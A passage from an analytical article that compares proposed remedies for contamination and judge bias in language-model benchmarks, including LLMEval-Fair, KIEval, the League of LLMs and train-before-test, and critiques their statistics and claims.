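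Over 30 months the researchers tested nearly 60 models. Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, came first with 93.7. When they drew new samples of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 questions, the models stayed in the same order, so the random selection of questions seems to have little effect on the ranking.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues also argue that contamination distorts the rankings on two public benchmarks, C-Eval and AGIEval, but their evidence is weak. The correlations between their ranking and the public ones range from 0.66 to 0.71, but they are based on six models, and none is statistically significant. Rankings can also differ because the tests cover different material.

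They then gave models 1,000 questions from each source with part of the text missing and counted how many each model completed in three attempts. Five of the six models completed more questions from C-Eval than from the private bank, as expected if C-Eval had leaked. The sixth, o3-mini, completed 75 private questions and only 45 from C-Eval. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 179 private questions, the same number as from the English part of AGIEval. A capable model can guess some missing text, and some of the exam questions may have been online before the researchers collected them.

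The paper links the two findings by claiming that C-Eval ranks the two models that completed the most questions, Claude Sonnet 4 and Doubao-1.5-Pro, two places too high. The published counts don't fit this account. DeepSeek-V3 completed 136 C-Eval questions, more than Doubao's 117, yet C-Eval ranks it two places lower than the private test does.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues have published all 220,000 questions in their previously private bank, so outsiders can check them, but developers can also train on them, deliberately or by accident. The researchers say they keep adding questions, and a future test would have to rely on the new ones.

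The score also depends on GPT-4o's judgment of both the answer and the quality of the explanation. GPT-4o agreed closely with human experts (kappa = 0.91). When the researchers compared three judges, they found that any bias toward a judge's own model family was at most 0.12 on the three-point scale, which they treat as no bias. But 0.12 out of 3 is 4 points out of 100, more than the gap between first and sixth place in their main results.

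### Rewritten and generated questions

Rewriting a public question takes less work than writing a new one, but a model that has learned the answer may still link it to the reworded question, as some models did in *LeakScale*. Rewriting works best against a model that has memorised a particular wording.

A generator can change the answer as well. A program that chooses from 19 values for trays, 19 for rolls and 50 for sales could turn the baker problem into 18,050 questions and calculate the answer to each, so memorising a few answers would hardly help. The organiser can publish the program, and no judge has to decide whether an answer is right. In theory, this remedy comes closest to avoiding all three defects.

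It does so by testing a narrow skill, since all 18,050 questions require the same two steps. A developer with the generator can also produce unlimited practice questions. More elaborate generators vary the steps too. Yu and colleagues cite one by Zhu and colleagues that builds each question from a graph, in which every node is a value or an operation and the links determine the order of the steps. Yu and colleagues object that such methods work only for particular tasks, such as multi-step reasoning. For example, no formula produces good questions about contract law and their correct answers.

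A generator can also change the difficulty by accident, as happened with the larger numbers in *GSM-Symbolic*.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

In some dynamic benchmarks, people write questions that the current model gets wrong, developers add these to the training data, and people then look for the next model's mistakes. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2023), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, prove that progress can stall after only three rounds, although the process is meant to keep the test hard and the models improving.

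The early rounds help because they make the models unlikely to fail on the same cases. Suppose a training method always reaches an error rate of 1% on the data it receives. The first model then fails on 1% of ordinary cases. The second trains on half ordinary cases and half cases the first got wrong. Its overall error is 1%, so its error on either half is at most 2%. Both models are therefore wrong on at most 2% of 1% of ordinary cases, or 0.02%.

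A third model trains on equal parts of ordinary cases, the first model's failures and the second model's failures, so its error on each part is at most 3%. It therefore fails together with the first model on at most 0.03% of ordinary cases, and with the second on at most 0.06%. The first two fail together on at most 0.02%. If the three models vote, the majority is wrong only where at least two of them fail, which is at most 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.11% of ordinary cases.

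More rounds don't necessarily bring another improvement like this, because the guarantee for each part weakens as the number of parts grows. In a mixture of ten equal parts, an overall error of 1% allows an error of up to 10% on any one part, so a new model can fix recent failures while bringing back old ones. Shirali and colleagues get even worse results when reference answers contain mistakes or data labelers disagree. A more complicated design, which runs several such sequences and combines them, guarantees more progress but requires far more resources.

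The theorem describes the worst case, not what usually happens. It also doesn't apply directly to LiveBench or LiveCodeBench, whose developers choose questions by date and don't intend them as training data. But it does mean that a plateau on a test built from models' failures may come from the test's design, even if better models are possible.

### An interview by another model

KIEval, the test by Yu and colleagues, asks follow-up questions because a student who has memorised an answer often fails at them. It begins with a question from an existing benchmark. GPT-4 then reads the candidate model's answer and asks something further about the same subject, for up to five rounds. GPT-4 also grades each reply for accuracy, logic, relevance, coherence and conciseness, and can end the conversation early if a reply is hopeless. Earlier replies count for more, and in a five-round conversation the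 first has 2.2 times the weight of the last.

The researchers interviewed seven models on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. Four of the models are examples of how much the interview results can differ from ordinary scores.

| Model | Average accuracy on the benchmarks | KIEval score |
|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B | 75.4% | 74.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.1% | 92.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70.2% | 81.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.4% | 72.4 |

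Yi 6B had the highest accuracy of the seven models, but in the interviews it did little better than Llama 2 7B, whose accuracy was 26 points lower. Yu and colleagues suggest that such a disparity can be a sign of contamination. It can also occur without contamination, because picking the right option and holding a conversation are different skills, and most of the five grades concern the conversation.

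Better evidence comes from the copies of Llama 2 that the researchers deliberately trained on a test. These copies scored higher on the test but did no better, or did worse, in the interviews. The interview therefore seems to resist this kind of leak, although the models were small and may have learned little beyond the answers. A stronger model might also use leaked material to prepare for the follow-up questions.

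In KIEval, GPT-4 interviews the models being tested. Outsiders can read the transcripts, and KIEval fixes GPT-4's random settings so that others can repeat the interviews for as long as that version of GPT-4 exists. But the models don't all get the same questions, since each question depends on the previous reply, and a good first answer may lead to a harder follow-up. GPT-4 also grades the replies, so its preferences decide the result. KIEval's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with human scores, but this doesn't rule out bias, because people may share GPT-4's preference for fluent replies.

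### Eight models examine one another

Guo and colleagues replace the single examiner with a group. In their League of LLMs, each of eight models in turn writes a difficult question with a reference answer, and the other seven answer it. Every model then uses the reference answer to grade all the answers except its own.

Each run has eight questions, with seven answers to each question and seven grades for each answer, so it produces 8 × 7 × 7 = 392 gradings. The researchers ran the league five times in mathematics and five times in programming, for a total of 1,960 gradings in each. In mathematics, a grader ranks the answers, and the best gets 6 points, the next 5, and so on. In programming, a grader scores each program out of 100 for qualities including correctness, efficiency and readability.

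| Model | Mathematics (out of 6) | Programming (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.14 | 89.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.19 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.88 | 76.6 |
| o3-mini | 3.57 | 79.5 |
| o1 | 3.42 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.85 | 67.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.55 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 1.82 | 55.6 |

A run of the league costs only about $1.87 in mathematics and $3.29 in programming. Its rankings resemble those of established tests, with correlations of 0.93 for LiveCodeBench and, in mathematics, 0.74 for MATH500 and 0.71 for AIME 2024. This agreement is reassuring, but it is awkward to use it as an argument for the league, which is meant to replace benchmarks that its designers distrust.

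The scores are less precise than the number of gradings suggests. All 1,960 gradings in a domain come from 40 questions, and the seven verdicts on each answer aren't independent. The paper gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mathematics score a 95% confidence interval from 2.37 to 2.76. But the model's average had a standard deviation of 0.65 across the five runs, so an interval based on the runs would be about 1.75 to 3.35.

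Guo and colleagues found that in 22 of 280 mathematics answers (7.9%), a model treated the question as familiar and applied the wrong method. They call this "memorization-based answering" and say that static benchmarks don't reveal it. People also make this mistake when a new problem resembles an old one, so these errors don't show that a model has seen any particular test question.

### Is agreement objective?

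The league's claim to objectivity rests mainly on the stability of its rankings. Guo and colleagues report a "top-k consistency" of 70.7% with k = 4, meaning that two rankings share, on average, 70.7% of their top four models. Chance alone would give 50%, since there are only eight models. The rankings agreed on first place only 43.3% of the time, though chance would give 12.5%.

Perfect consistency wouldn't prove that the grades were right either. If the model that writes a question gets the reference answer wrong, and six of the seven other models make the same mistake, all the graders may put the only correct answer last. The ranking would be completely stable, and running the league again with the same models could reproduce the error. When the researchers hid the reference answers from the graders, the rankings stayed largely the same. They regard this as a sign of robustness, but it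 would also happen if the models shared the same misconceptions.

The paper's showcase question illustrates both the danger and how hard it is to notice. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote it, and the researchers praise its novelty. For each whole number n, the solver writes n in base 3, adds the digits and calls the sum S(n). The question asks whether the function

F(s) = Σ (−1)^S(n) / n^s

extends to s = 0, and what its value is there. It looks forbidding, but 3 is odd, so every power of 3 is odd and S(n) is odd exactly when n is. The number 5, for example, is 12 in base 3, and its digits add up to 3. The digit sums can therefore be dropped, leaving −1 + 1/2^s − 1/3^s + …, which is a textbook function (the alternating zeta function) with its sign reversed. Its value at zero is −1/2.

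Gemini's reference answer does not include this. It ends with an infinite series of logarithms divided by ln 3, which equals −1/2, though this is not obvious. A model that found the shortcut and answered "−1/2" would be marked correct only if the graders recognised that the two are equal. The researchers report that most models got the question wrong and take this as evidence that the question separates strong models from weak ones. DeepSeek-R1's answer, 1, was certainly wrong.

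At least three people checked every question and reference answer and found none unsolvable or inconsistent. The check helps, but the league is supposed to work without human adjudication. The researchers also compared the mathematics questions with 9,322 items from public benchmarks and found that they shared only about 5% of their five-word sequences, but a question that disguises a textbook function would easily pass that comparison.

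In programming, the graders read the code, but the procedure doesn't include running it. Marks for readability and organisation depend partly on taste. The league also scores how well a model sets questions by how badly the other models do on them, so a faulty question or a wrong reference answer could raise the score of the model that wrote it.

The same scores led the researchers to suspect favouritism, because OpenAI's three models gave one another's programs an average of 79.9 and other companies' programs 70.9, a significant difference of 9 points. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's programs may have been better. Their published averages imply that the five models from other companies also scored OpenAI's programs about 7 points higher, at 76.5 compared with 69.5 for the remaining programs. That leaves only about 2 points as a possible sign of favouritism.

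Judged by its designers' four criteria, the league is dynamic, and it is largely transparent because the researchers published the prompts and code. Whether its questions reach a professional standard depends on examples like Gemini's. It isn't objective in the sense they intend, because it replaces voters' preferences with those of eight models. Testing the answers with a program or proof checker would improve it more than adding a ninth model.

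### The same preparation for every model

All these remedies try to stop models from preparing for the test, but the alternative is to let every model prepare equally. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) showed in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that models differ in how much they have trained on the kind of task a benchmark uses, which can make a worse model look better. This training needn't involve any leaked questions, so searching for leaks won't reveal it.

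Suppose model A has been trained on thousands of multiple-choice science questions and scores 70%, while model B has been trained on few and scores 62%. The evaluator then trains both on the same practice set. A rises only to 72% because it had little left to learn, while B rises to 76%. B is therefore the better model for anyone willing to train it on some practice questions first.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's practice questions, not its test questions, making 1,464 copies in all. They then checked whether the models ranked in the same order on different benchmarks.

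Their measure is Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Rankings compared | Models as released | After equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| MRPC (recognising paraphrases) and the others | 0.23 | 0.73 |
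| Benchmarks and prediction of ordinary text | 0.47 | 0.73 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.51 means two benchmarks rank about 76% of pairs of models in the same order, and a τ of 0.74 means 87%. Agreement improved for 95% of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. A single underlying factor accounted for 85% of the variation in scores, up from 69%, and this factor rose with the amount of computation used in pre-training.

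This is good evidence that unequal practice causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks, but agreement doesn't prove validity. After preparation, benchmarks of different abilities agreed nearly as well as benchmarks of the same ability. That helps when choosing one general-purpose model, but it may mean that a mathematics test and a reading test no longer measure different things. The method also doesn't remove ordinary contamination. If model A has memorised the test answers, it can keep that advantage after both models have practised.

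Equal preparation also measures how well a model performs after it has been adapted, but many people use a model as the company supplies it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt reply that users typically adapt a model to their own work. That is more true of companies with their own data than of someone asking a chatbot about a tax form.

Closed models are hard to include because an evaluator can't train a model directly without its weights. Some companies will train a customer's copy on their own servers, but others don't easily allow it. The companies that do allow it control the training method, so an outsider can't confirm that two companies' models were trained the same way. The researchers consider this difficulty the providers' fault and hope the method will encourage them to allow such training. They tested only models with fewer than 14 billion parameters, so it isn't known whether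 the rankings of the strongest models would agree equally well. Many newer benchmarks also lack practice questions.

### The remedies compared

The table shows how each remedy fares on the three defects.

| Remedy | Contamination that remains | Can outsiders check the test? | Whose preferences affect the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | Questions can leak once public | Not the newest questions | Nobody's |
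| LiveCodeBench | No problems newer than April 2025 | Yes | Nobody's |
| LLMEval-Fair | The bank is now public | Yes, since its publication | GPT-4o's |
| Generated questions | Familiar patterns | Yes, if the generator is public | Nobody's, if a program grades |
| KIEval | Public starting questions | Yes, from transcripts | GPT-4's |
| League of LLMs | Familiar problems in disguise | Mostly | The competing models' |
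| Train-before-test | Memorised test answers | Yes, for open models | Nobody's, if answers are fixed |
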